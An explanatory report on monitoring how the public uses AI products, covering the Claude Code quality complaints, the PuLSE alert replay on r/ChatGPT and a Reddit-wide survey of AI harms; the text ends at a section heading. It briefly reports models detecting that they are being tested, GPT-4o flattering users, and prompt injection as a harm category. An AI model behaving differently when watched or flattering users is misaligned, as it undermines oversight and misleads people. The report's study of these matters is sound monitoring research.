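# Real-time monitoring of how the public uses AI products, and what it can tell decision-makers

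## What is real-time monitoring of AI products, and who wants it?

Real-time monitoring of AI products means repeatedly measuring how the public uses, experiences and judges them after release. AI companies, academic researchers and government bodies do it, using sources that range from forum posts to national surveys. It is also called societal monitoring, which distinguishes it from the older engineering practice of tracking a system's error rates and running times.

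On 4 March 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" of Claude Code, its tool for writing software, so that the model would spend less time thinking before it answered. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and the company had to decide whether the complaints reflected a real fault or were just the usual grumbling.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and could not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in tests. Two further changes made the complaints harder to interpret. A bug shipped on 26 March made the model lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an instruction added on 16 April to keep answers short made its code worse. Each change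 affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, nearly five weeks after lowering it. A week later, Nolan (2026) reported on the anger of Claude's users in the business press, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

Much the same had happened the summer before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes complaints that began in early August 2025. The company started investigating only when they grew more frequent late in the month, and it found three infrastructure bugs. Users had a valid complaint both times. But companies seldom write postmortems about complaints that turn out to be unfounded, so these two cases cannot show how often a burst of complaints reflects a real problem.

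### Why testing before release is not enough

Anthropic had tested its changes. The 26 March bug got past human and automated code review and several layers of automated tests, partly because it appeared only in stale sessions. The 16 April instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and staff found a 3% drop on one test only when they later ran a broader set. Better tests might have caught both problems, but nobody can write a test for an effect that nobody has thought of. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* that a technology with close to a billion users will inevitably have effects that its makers did not predict.

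Some harms also take time to develop. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes people on the discussion site Reddit grieving for AI companions that companies had discontinued. A laboratory test of the model would not reveal this grief, which arises when a company withdraws a companion after people have grown attached to it over a long time. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds two technical reasons why laboratory tests can miss problems. A model may give different answers to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

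The policy argument for monitoring AI systems after release developed in 2024. In *Safe beyond sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) pointed out that an AI system's performance may change in a new setting or when somebody connects it to another tool, such as a web browser. Testing a system's ability, for instance with school exam questions, reveals little about its effects on society, and some effects arise only when two AI systems interact.

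Later that year, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) set out how governments could do this in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They want officials to gather three kinds of information: which firms and sectors have built AI models into their work, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. The benefit comes from combining the three, as in their example of screening job applications. If many firms use the same biased model, an applicant may be rejected by all of them instead of just one, and an investigator would need both the usage figures and the complaints to see why.

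Their evidence comes from other industries and is mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths by investigating accidents, though only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows the report. Stein and colleagues themselves call the record "at least partly effective". It supports monitoring that somebody acts on much more strongly than it supports collecting data alone. The two texts also share two authors, so they are closer to one line of argument than to two independent findings.

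One objection to the programme is that people type private matters into chatbots. Stein and Dunlop accept that government scanning of consumers' conversations would limit political freedom. Companies also fear that figures on usage by sector would reveal market opportunities to competitors. Monitoring costs money, and industry-funded monitoring can be poor. The usual answer to the privacy objection is to share totals instead of conversations, much as British card payment firms already share totals with the Office for National Statistics. Totals can show that many people ask a chatbot for medical advice, but not whether the advice was bad. The European Union's AI Act already obliges some companies to report on their products after sale, so the debate in Europe is now about how to monitor rather than whether to.

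### From data stream to decision

Whatever its source, monitoring passes through the same steps. It starts with a *data stream*, a regularly renewed source of observations such as the posts on a forum. From the stream an analyst computes an *indicator*, a number worked out the same way every time. One example is the share of posts about emotional support:

indicator = the day's posts about emotional support ÷ all of the day's posts

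The *baseline* is the past level of the indicator. An *alert* is a notice that the indicator has moved further from its baseline than a preset rule allows. For example, if the share has averaged 2% over the past year and the rule allows a rise of up to half the baseline, an alert is sent when the share exceeds 3%. The *decision* is the last step, when somebody changes the product, orders a closer study or does nothing. Dai and colleagues built a system named PuLSE that automates the steps up to and including the alert, processing posts from r/ChatGPT, Reddit's forum about ChatGPT, day by day.

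Monitoring can fail at any step in this chain. In 2025 NIST held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and Rao and colleagues compiled the problems they raised. Participants often did not know what to measure. They asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They were also unsure what an organisation should do after spotting an anomaly. Rao and colleagues studied only AI systems themselves, not wider social indicators, where the same gaps are likely to be larger. Anthropic's trouble in March 2026 arose in the middle of the chain. The company was collecting user feedback, but the early complaints did not stand out from the usual variation.

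### Four data streams

Public posts are the easiest to obtain, because outsiders can read them on platforms such as Reddit, and new ones appear all day. Dai and colleagues worked with 137,154 posts from a single forum over three years, and Rowe and colleagues searched 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums over 18 months. Posts also include the views of people who do not use a product but are affected by it. For example, someone may fear that a company has taken their data without permission, which no company log would show.

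Usage records are a company's own data on conversations and accounts. They show what people do with a product, including what they don't discuss in public. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI laboratories hold the data on real-world use. Outsiders mostly get summaries, which answer the questions the company chose to ask. One such summary is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a set of figures on ChatGPT. OpenAI planned quarterly updates, and the edition of 26 October 2026 draws on a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026, excluding those from enterprise accounts. On 26 June 2026, Anthropic updated its own index of how people use Claude. Researchers can also ask users for data directly. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their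 ChatGPT conversations over twelve months.

Surveys reach people who neither post online nor chat with AI products, but the polling firms, universities and statistical offices that run them do so in waves, which can be far apart. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) gathered about 1,800 questions from 218 studies for *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, but knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States. They had pairs of results from different dates instead. For example, 38% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in December 2022, and 52% did in August 2023. Small differences in wording can change the answers considerably, so comparisons over time are safest when the same pollster has asked the same question twice.

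Incident reports describe single events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states, runs a monitor that uses language models to find such events in news from around the world. Rowe and colleagues report that it contains over 17,000. The AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit cases, has over 1,600 reports. Both are updated as new cases come in, but a harm that no journalist covers may never enter them. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about this dependence on the press.

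"Real time" therefore has no fixed meaning. It can mean daily for forum posts, every two months for a frequent survey, and quarterly for published usage figures. A company can look at its own records much sooner than it publishes them.

### The terms of measurement

A count means little without its *denominator*, the total it is compared with, such as all users, all messages or all posts. In the week after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, r/ChatGPT averaged 700 posts a day, compared with 125 over the full three years. Posts on a given subject could therefore have increased more than fivefold while their share of the forum stayed the same.

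*Measurement validity* is the degree to which an indicator measures what the analyst thinks it measures. The share of r/ChatGPT posts about programming fell over the three years, but Dai and colleagues suggest that programming with ChatGPT had become too routine to post about. If so, the share is a poor guide to how many people do it.

*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the people or events observed differ systematically from those of interest. A participant in the NIST workshops gave the example of pop-up surveys, which people tend to ignore or answer only when they are unhappy.

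A filter's *precision* is the share of the cases it flags that are relevant, and its *recall* is the share of all relevant cases that it flags. Rowe and colleagues had a language model search their set of posts for accounts of AI harm, then checked 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. Precision was 0.70, since 35 of the 50 flagged posts concerned AI harm. Recall was 0.97, since the model had missed only one relevant post among the other 50. They aimed for high recall to avoid missing unusual descriptions of harm, and removed the false hits in a later step.

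The recall figure is somewhat too high because the check used equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, whereas unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one in the whole collection. If the model wrongly left out one in 50 of the unflagged posts there too, recall would be nearer 0.8. One missed post is too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why readers should ask how the testers drew their sample.

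A *false alarm* is an alert sent when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day, of which 2% on average concern emotional support. By chance alone, four or more such posts will appear on about one day in seven, so a rule that sends an alert whenever the daily share reaches twice the average would produce about one false alarm a week. Measuring the share over a month of 3,000 posts makes a doubling by chance almost impossible, but it also delays the warning.

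### Three users, three questions

A product team wants to know what to change. It knows what it changed and when, and it can often undo a change within days, so it can tolerate some false alarms. The complaints that helped the Claude Code team were specific, and Anthropic thanked the users who had sent in feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

A safety team wants monitoring to help it decide what to test. It cares more about rare, serious cases than about the average user, so recall matters more than precision. In the process Rao and colleagues describe, reports from real use are meant to suggest new tests, which the next model has to pass before release.

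A regulator with a small staff and thousands of AI products to oversee needs to know which uses are common and which are growing so it can decide where to look. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how often people use AI for purposes such as therapy, medical questions or screening job applications, and set their priorities accordingly. Dreksler and colleagues would also take public attitudes into account, arguing that rules may lose legitimacy if they ignore what people think.

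The same alert can thus lead to different work. If posts about emotional support rise on a forum, the product team will review its latest update, and the safety team will write tests of how the model answers a user in distress. The regulator has to begin by asking the company how many people are involved, because it doesn't have the company's figures on total use.

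## Can public posts give early warning of a harm?

A regulator or researcher outside the AI companies who wants early warning of a harm would naturally start with public posts. It is hard to test whether these posts give early warning, because nobody knows in advance which harm to look for. Dai and colleagues therefore used past posts. They looked back over three years of r/ChatGPT to see what had changed, then ran their monitoring system, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), over the same posts as if it were processing them day by day. In this replay, PuLSE sent an alert in October 2024 about people using ChatGPT as a therapist. The behaviour of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, was not widely debated in public until April 2025.

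### The posts and their authors

The collection runs from 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to 30 November 2025. Dai and colleagues excluded deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. The remaining 137,154 posts came from 89,346 users, with a median of 107 posts a day.

The median user posted once in three years, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times. On a typical day, about half the posts come from people who had never posted there before. A few enthusiasts therefore cannot account for the trends, but the people who post may still differ from ChatGPT users as a whole.

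### From text to features

Dai and colleagues wanted the subjects to come from the posts themselves, because someone who read 107 posts a day and noted their subjects would tend to find the ones they already had in mind.

An *embedding model* from OpenAI turns each post's title and text into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. A *sparse autoencoder*, which is a small neural network, then summarises each list as 128 numbers called features, at most four of which can be above zero. It rebuilds the original list from these features, and training adjusts the network to bring the rebuilt list closer to the original. Because at most four features can describe a post, each feature comes to represent something that many posts have in common, such as trouble logging in.

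To name each feature, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, some posts that activated the feature strongly and some that did not, and asked it how the two groups differed. They kept the best of three suggested descriptions. The same model then answered three times whether each description fit each post, and the majority answer decided the label. The researchers discarded 42 features that were too general, too rare, or about images and product releases. The indicator for each of the remaining 86 is the share of a day's posts that carry its label.

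The choice of method seems to matter little at this step. Two older techniques, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, both found therapy as a subject. K-means produced one-to-one matches for 83 of the 128 features, and principal component analysis did so for 76.

### Looking back for changes of slope

For the look back, Dai and colleagues smoothed each indicator with a 30-day average and fitted a line that could bend only on twelve dates. Each date was a major OpenAI release, from access for software developers on 1 March 2023 to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The formula is

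share on day t = b + Σ gⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

where b is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of release j, and gⱼ is the change of slope on that date. The "max" term is zero before the release and afterwards counts the days since it. If GPT-4o's release is the only bend, for example, the line is flat until 13 May 2024 and then rises or falls by the same amount every day.

The program increases the number of bends until another would improve the fit by less than 1%. To check that a bend did not depend on a few posts, the researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples and kept the bends that appeared in at least half. They also tested whether each share had changed by at least 10% over the period, using a stricter threshold because they were testing 86 features at once.

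Most of the changes are what one would expect as a new product becomes familiar. Predictions about the future of AI fell from 5.6% of posts in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025. Among posts asking for help, the share asking for guidance or how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% over the same period. The share about feeling attached to it, or treating it as a companion, rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares started to climb more steeply when GPT-4o was released. This change appeared in 79 of the 100 resamples for therapy but only 63 for companionship, so its date is less certain for companionship.

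Two smaller subjects, giving ChatGPT a name and having a romantic relationship with it, also became more common. If the significance marks here mean the same as in the study's other tables, all four increases remain significant after correction for 86 tests, but the increase in long, poetic texts written by ChatGPT does not. The changes in posts about AI sentience and in personal stories of benefit are not significant even without the correction.

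Therapy and companionship are largely separate subjects on the forum, which had 2,253 posts about therapy, 2,926 about companionship and only 364 about both. Words such as "trauma" and "anxiety" are typical of therapy posts, while "personality" and "friend" are typical of companionship posts. Complaints of a recent drop in quality are more than twice as likely in companionship posts as in the average post, but only a third as likely in therapy posts. People who treat ChatGPT as a companion seem especially sensitive to updates.

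Public posts showed this sensitivity when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the week of the release, 1,332 posts complained about a model version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, although emotional engagement made up only 1.9% of messages by OpenAI's count.

### The two live tests

An analyst looking back can fit a line through all three years, but live monitoring requires checking each day, using only the data so far, whether the latest posts differ enough from earlier ones to be worth reporting. PuLSE uses two kinds of test for this.

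One PuLSE check tests whether the features still describe the posts. The autoencoder's error in rebuilding a post is low for the kinds of posts it trained on and rises when people start writing about something new. When the error on new posts stays more than 5% above the error on the training posts for long enough, PuLSE sends an alert and learns a new set of features from all the posts so far.

In the replay, Dai and colleagues started with 64 features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, up to 23 March 2023. PuLSE retrained itself three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The new sets reflected changes in the products people used. The last retraining, for example, dropped a feature about Google's chatbot Bard and added one about its successor, Gemini. Three retrainings in over two and a half years suggest the forum's subjects change slowly enough for a monitor to keep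 up.

The other test checks whether a particular feature has grown. An analyst chooses which features to watch, and can add or drop some at any time, as long as each new test uses only posts that arrive after it starts. The baseline is the feature's average level up to that day. Every day, PuLSE adds

ln(1 + λ(x − μ₀))

to a running sum, and it sends an alert when the sum passes ln(1/α). Here x is the day's share of posts with the feature, and μ₀ is the baseline multiplied by a tolerance, which the researchers set at 1.05 so that tiny increases would not count. α is the highest acceptable chance of ever sending a false alarm. λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that starts at 0 and increases while the share stays above μ₀.

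### Why daily checks do not add false alarms

The rule can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets every morning that the day's share, x, will be above μ₀. The gambler must set the stake, λ, before seeing the day's posts. That evening, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(x − μ₀), so it grows if the share was above μ₀ and shrinks if it was below. The running sum is the logarithm of the gambler's money. With α at 0.1, the alert comes when the gambler has £10.

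If the share has not really grown, the bets break even at best, and the gambler will have no more than £1 on average, however long the game lasts. If many such gamblers each stopped on reaching £10, and more than one in ten got there, their average would be above £1, which is impossible in a game that is fair at best. The chance of ever reaching £10 is therefore at most one in ten. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality.

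The limit applies to the whole game, so the analyst can check the sum every day without raising the chance of a false alarm. If the analyst instead applies an ordinary test afresh to each day's posts, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one within 60 days is 95%.

For the growth tests, the limit applies to the chance of any false alert since the analyst last changed the list of features. For the retraining test, it applies to the expected proportion of retrainings that were unnecessary.

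### A worked example

Suppose a feature has a baseline of 2%, so μ₀ is 2.1%, and its true share then doubles to 4%. With λ fixed at 1, each day adds ln(1 + 0.04 − 0.021), or about 0.0188, to the sum. If α is 0.1, the sum has to pass ln(10), or about 2.303, which takes 123 days.

An analyst can watch 64 features under the same overall limit on false alarms by dividing α equally among them. The sum for each feature must then pass ln(640), about 6.461, which takes 344 days. In practice λ starts at 0 and has to rise, which adds about 12 days. Small changes take far longer to detect, and a rise from 2% to 2.2% would take more than six years even for a feature tracked alone.

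These long waits come mostly from the cap on λ. The limit on false alarms would hold for any λ up to 1/μ₀, about 48 in this example, because the gambler still could not lose more than the money in hand. With λ fixed at 10, a feature tracked alone would cause an alert after 14 days. But a larger λ would also cause quick alerts when a single news story fills the forum for a few days. The low cap suits a search for lasting changes, but a safety team that wanted faster warnings could raise it and accept more alerts about short-lived ones.

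### When the alerts would have come

Dai and colleagues ran the growth test on several therapy-related features and varied how many features the analyst was watching at the same time. The table shows the alert dates for tests that began once PuLSE had learned the feature.

| Feature | Learned in | Tracked alone | One of 3 | One of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | April 2024 | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |
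| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | September 2023 | 25 October 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | September 2023 | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | September 2023 | 1 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | April 2024 | 8 March 2025 | 11 April 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

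The earliest alert came 160 days after GPT-4o's release. Restarting the therapist test on the release day would have moved its alerts by at most one day.

The first set of features, from March 2023, included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never causes an alert, even when tracked alone. Dai and colleagues think it captured later posts about therapy too poorly. The October alert therefore depended on the retraining of April 2024, which happened to produce a sharper feature a few weeks before GPT-4o came out. With the broader feature from 2023, "medical and psychological advice", a team watching 64 features would have had no alert until the end of May 2025. Nobody running such a system could have known beforehand whether its therapist feature was good enough.

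According to Dai and colleagues, the number of features tracked typically shifts the dates by only a few weeks for a strong feature. That is roughly right for the therapist feature, whose dates differ by eight weeks between tracking it alone and tracking it among 64, but the gap for "medical and psychological advice" is more than five months.

Gratitude caused an alert at almost the same time as therapy. Dai and colleagues concede that gratitude was not an obvious thing to monitor. A product manager who learned that users were thanking ChatGPT more often might well have taken it as good news.

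The dates also suggest that the therapist feature activated on many posts about related subjects, not just therapy. If the test ran as published, with λ never above 1, the sum could climb from ln(10) on 20 October to ln(640) on 17 December only if the daily share averaged about seven percentage points above μ₀. Yet even a year later, the language model labelled only 3.0% of posts as therapy. Because the live test counts every post that activates the feature at all, an analyst would have had to read a sample of those posts to find out what was growing.

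### What the press and OpenAI had already said

Dai and colleagues write in their abstract that PuLSE could detect the trend months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged "this impact", which is true of the effect on users at large, but OpenAI had acknowledged the risk before any of the alerts. Its safety document for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, has a section of about 300 words on emotional reliance, which mentions users whose language suggested that they were forming a connection with the model.

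The Washington Post covered AI therapy on 25 October 2024, five days after the earliest alert and four days before the alert for a team watching three features. Bloomberg followed on 24 December. Dai and colleagues point out that most such coverage relied on personal stories and that little was known about how many people used chatbots for therapy. PuLSE could not have provided that number either, because it counts posts rather than people.

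Systematic evidence appeared in March 2025, when OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies. In one, researchers analysed more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 consenting people and asked them how the conversations had made them feel, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. The other was a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.

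Such studies take time to plan, so OpenAI must have thought the question worth investigating some time before March. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "closely tracking" the matter for about a year. If so, the tracking began around the time of the safety document, before PuLSE's first alert.

Reporting suggests that OpenAI still did not know the scale of the problem. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. According to MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article, which is not a separate source, executives learned of some strange conversations from users' emails in March 2025, the month the two studies came out.

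The article also describes how one idea from the research, a reminder to take a break during very long sessions, lapsed for months. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. An alert based on Reddit posts would probably have had weaker evidence and met the same doubts.

The table compares two alert dates for the therapist feature with the main public events. The last event is OpenAI's announcement, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

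| Public event | Date | Lead if tracked alone (20 October 2024) | Lead if one of 64 (17 December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety document mentions emotional reliance | August 2024 | None | None |
| The Washington Post covers AI therapy | 25 October 2024 | 5 days | None |
| OpenAI and MIT publish their studies | March 2025 | 5 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users | 29 April 2025 | 6 months | 4 months |
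| Rolling Stone reports on psychosis linked to ChatGPT | May 2025 | Over 6 months | Over 4 months |
| OpenAI announces better responses to distress | 27 October 2025 | 12 months | 10 months |

### How much hindsight went into the result

Dai and colleagues picked the therapy features by hand, already knowing that therapy had become important. A team without that knowledge might have watched all 64 features, so 17 December is a fairer date for the warning than the October dates. It is still more than four months before the GPT-4o update became a scandal.

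But such a team would have had other alerts to deal with, and the study does not report how many. In the look back, about a dozen other subjects also rose significantly, including hallucinations, error messages and lost conversations. Alerts about these would have been correct too. The cap on false alarms limits only the alerts caused by chance, so somebody still has to judge which real changes matter.

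Dai and colleagues reply that a feature about therapy was available from March 2023, long before anyone knew the outcome. Therapy was also an obvious concern, and researchers were already studying how well chatbots performed as therapists, so an attentive analyst could well have put it on a short list. However, the feature available in March 2023 is the one that never caused an alert.

The replay also used later tools and data. Its features were named by GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so a monitor running in October 2024 would have needed another model. The replay excluded posts with fewer than two comments, using counts that the researchers updated in January 2026, whereas a live monitor would have to wait for comments to arrive. Neither difference is likely to move the dates by much, but they make the replay an approximation of what a team could have done at the time.

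It is also uncertain whether the rise began with GPT-4o, because the fitted line could bend only at the twelve release dates. The nearest alternatives to GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 were 10 January and 30 July. If posts about therapy had begun to increase in late March or in June, the closest permitted date would still have been 13 May. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts on 1 April and launched its memory feature on 29 April, but the line could not bend on either date. Dai and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that the posts rose "immediately" after the release, and in another "almost immediately", but a 30-day average is not precise enough to show this.

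Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. A full causal analysis would have to assume that nothing else changed the trend at the same time, and they note that several related product changes came close together. They still find it striking that so many of the emotional subjects bend upwards in the same few months. Five of the seven do so at GPT-4o or at the next release on the list, an improved voice mode. The timing makes a link with OpenAI's products in mid-2024 plausible but does not show which product was responsible.

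This uncertainty affects the response to the alert more than the alert itself. The growth test does not need release dates, and would have given the same October dates whatever caused the rise. A regulator could have used the alert to decide whether to ask OpenAI for figures, but a product team would have needed to know the cause before deciding what to change.

A rise in the share of posts about therapy can also come from a fall in posts about other things. For example, the forum changed its policy on users sharing their own projects in mid-2024, and such posts fell from 4.2% of the total to 1.7% over the three years. That drop would raise a 2% share to only about 2.05%, far too little to explain the rise. Dai and colleagues add that the total number of posts does not follow any of the trends they report.

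### A growing use is not yet a harm

The October alert was about people using ChatGPT for therapy, and many of those who posted about it were pleased. Dai and colleagues found that 20% of the posts about therapy included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Some users wrote that therapy was too expensive, or that ChatGPT was more patient than their therapist. Such posts don't show whether the advice was good, and users may be poor judges of that. OpenAI would have had to examine conversations or follow up with users to find out whether the trend was doing harm.

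In 2025, the public became alarmed that some people had lost touch with reality after long conversations with ChatGPT. The features closest to this harm are probably those about AI consciousness and spirituality. Tracked alone, they trigger alerts in February and March, before the Rolling Stone story in May. But a team watching all 64 features would have received both alerts in May, when the story was already in the press. PuLSE's warning therefore came much earlier for the growing use than for the harm to some users.

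Dai and colleagues write that nobody can know what would have happened if someone had acted, and they make no claim about what anyone should have done with the information. They claim only that it was there "if anyone had been paying attention". The abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the study, goes a little further. In its statement of policy significance, they write that some kinds of impact "could, and perhaps should, have been identified sooner". The replay supports the claim that the growth of emotional use could have been identified sooner. Whether it should have been depends on how many other alerts a team would have had to investigate, which the replay leaves open.

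No other research group appears to have repeated the replay, either on r/ChatGPT or on a forum about another product. The closest support comes from Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), who analysed ChatGPT conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that emotional engagement grew over time. This makes it less likely that the trend exists only among people who post on Reddit, but it does not test the alert dates.

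Dai and colleagues also run a public website that applies their methods to new posts every day. The site could test those methods in a way that a replay cannot, if the team fixes the list of features in advance and keeps a dated record of every alert. Other researchers could then count how many alerts came before a harm was widely known, how many pointed to nothing important, and which harms PuLSE missed.

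## What kinds of harm do wider searches of social media find?

PuLSE followed one forum about one product, so it could not detect harms that people discussed elsewhere. Rowe and colleagues at Google searched 1,000 Reddit forums, including ones for delivery drivers and users of companion apps. They wanted to know which harms people describe in their own words, and whether experts' lists of AI risks leave any out.

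### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

The researchers began with 90 hand-picked forums and labelled 124 posts from them. They used these labelled posts to write instructions for a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to identify posts that described a harm from AI. Complaints about "bots" in general did not count, and hypothetical harms counted only if the writer was clearly anxious or distressed about them.

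They then ran the model on a sample of posts from every active Reddit forum in May and June 2026, and kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts. From these forums they collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model flagged 575,000 of them, about one in ten.

To sort the flagged posts, the model summarised each one and extracted short phrases from the summary, such as "API token leaks". It repeatedly merged the resulting 1.6 million phrases, in batches of 200, until 43,000 were left. The researchers then put the 20,000 most common phrases in a single prompt and told the model to group them into categories with two to eight subcategories each. It produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories, then used the full posts to assign each one to every subcategory that fitted. The computing cost about $3,500 in total, cheap enough to repeat often.

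The researchers did not give the model any existing list of risks, because they wanted the categories to come from the posts. But the model's tendencies seem to have shaped the result. Eleven of the 12 categories have exactly four subcategories and the other has three, and real harms are unlikely to divide so evenly. Rowe and colleagues emphasize that they found four distinct kinds of privacy harm where an expert list has only one. The distinctions may be useful, but the number four probably means little, since almost every category has four subcategories.

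Two researchers checked the 129 labels on 60 posts and judged 89% of the labels correct. Before discussing their differences, they had agreed only 72% of the time, so many of the posts could reasonably be sorted in more than one way.

### What people complain about

The table shows the share of flagged posts in each category. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several categories.

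| Category | Share of flagged posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and other inaccuracies | 16% | Ignoring the user's instructions |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical glitches and outages | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform rules and lack of redress | 14% | Blocking harmless content |
| Privacy | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
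| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Treatment of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 9% | Faulty smart devices and robots |
| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Tricking a model with hidden instructions |
| Copyright and creative work | 2% | Copying artists' styles |

Frustration ranks first partly because people who describe another harm are usually frustrated too. Rowe and colleagues regard many of these posts as routine complaints that matter less to policymakers.

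Of the roughly 82,000 posts counted as psychological distress, half express anxiety about AI itself, such as the fear that it will end the writer's career. Another 19,100 concern dependence on a chatbot. Only 5,393 involve severe crises, including self-harm and delusions, which is just under 1% of flagged posts across all categories. The category for autonomous agents and devices is similarly broad, and nearly half its posts are about products such as robot vacuum cleaners.

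Some of the detail would be hard to get from any other source. One delivery worker accepted an order at 2.45 pm, was told to collect it by 2.43 pm, and then lost points for lateness. Another user had confided in a chatbot as a therapist, deleted the account, and was still terrified that the chats would leak. Nothing had leaked in that case, but the study deliberately counts such fears as harms, so its 36,000 posts about exposed personal information include both actual and feared leaks.

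### Comparison with an expert list

Rowe and colleagues checked their list for gaps against the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts the risks in published research into 24 types. Their list fully covers 13 of these, partly covers eight and omits three: the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. A few posts mentioned these three, but not enough to form a category.

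The gaps arise because over 70% of the posts are written by the person harmed. People can describe how software rejected their job application within minutes, but they can hardly say from experience that a few companies have gained too much power.

The MIT list also lacks specific entries for grief over a discontinued AI companion, unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, and the extra work that falls on staff when an employer adopts AI too early. Some of these could fit under MIT's broader headings, so experts had not necessarily overlooked them. But a team designing a companion app will learn more from the specific label "grief from AI companion discontinuation" than from the broad heading "overreliance and unsafe use".

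Rowe and colleagues' method fully covered 13 of the 24 types of harm in the comparison. They conclude that it reliably finds all the well-documented harms from people's interactions with AI, but the result better supports a narrower claim, that it finds harms which individuals notice and can attribute to AI.

### How many posts did the filter miss?

All these counts depend on the first step, in which the model picked out the harm posts. The researchers' check of that step, which found 35 harm posts among 50 flagged ones and one among 50 unflagged, gives these figures when scaled up to the full collection:

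harm posts found = 575,000 × 35/50 ≈ 402,000

harm posts missed = 5,125,000 × 1/50 ≈ 102,000

recall = 402,000 ÷ (402,000 + 102,000) ≈ 0.80

If the researchers had found two missed posts among the 50 unflagged posts they checked, instead of one, estimated recall would have been 66%. With none, it would have been 100%. The usual 95% margin of error for one miss in 50 puts recall between about 42% and 99%. Checking 1,000 unflagged posts and finding the same rate of misses would narrow the range to about 72–87%.

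The filter's precision of only 0.70 is a bigger problem for the shares in the table, because it means that about 172,000 of the flagged posts do not concern AI harm. Rowe and colleagues relied on the sorting step to remove these posts, but the model put only 21,629 posts under "Other". Most of the irrelevant posts therefore probably remained in the 12 categories, and many may be under user frustration, where a routine complaint fits most easily.

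### Three trends, and a problem with the choice of forums

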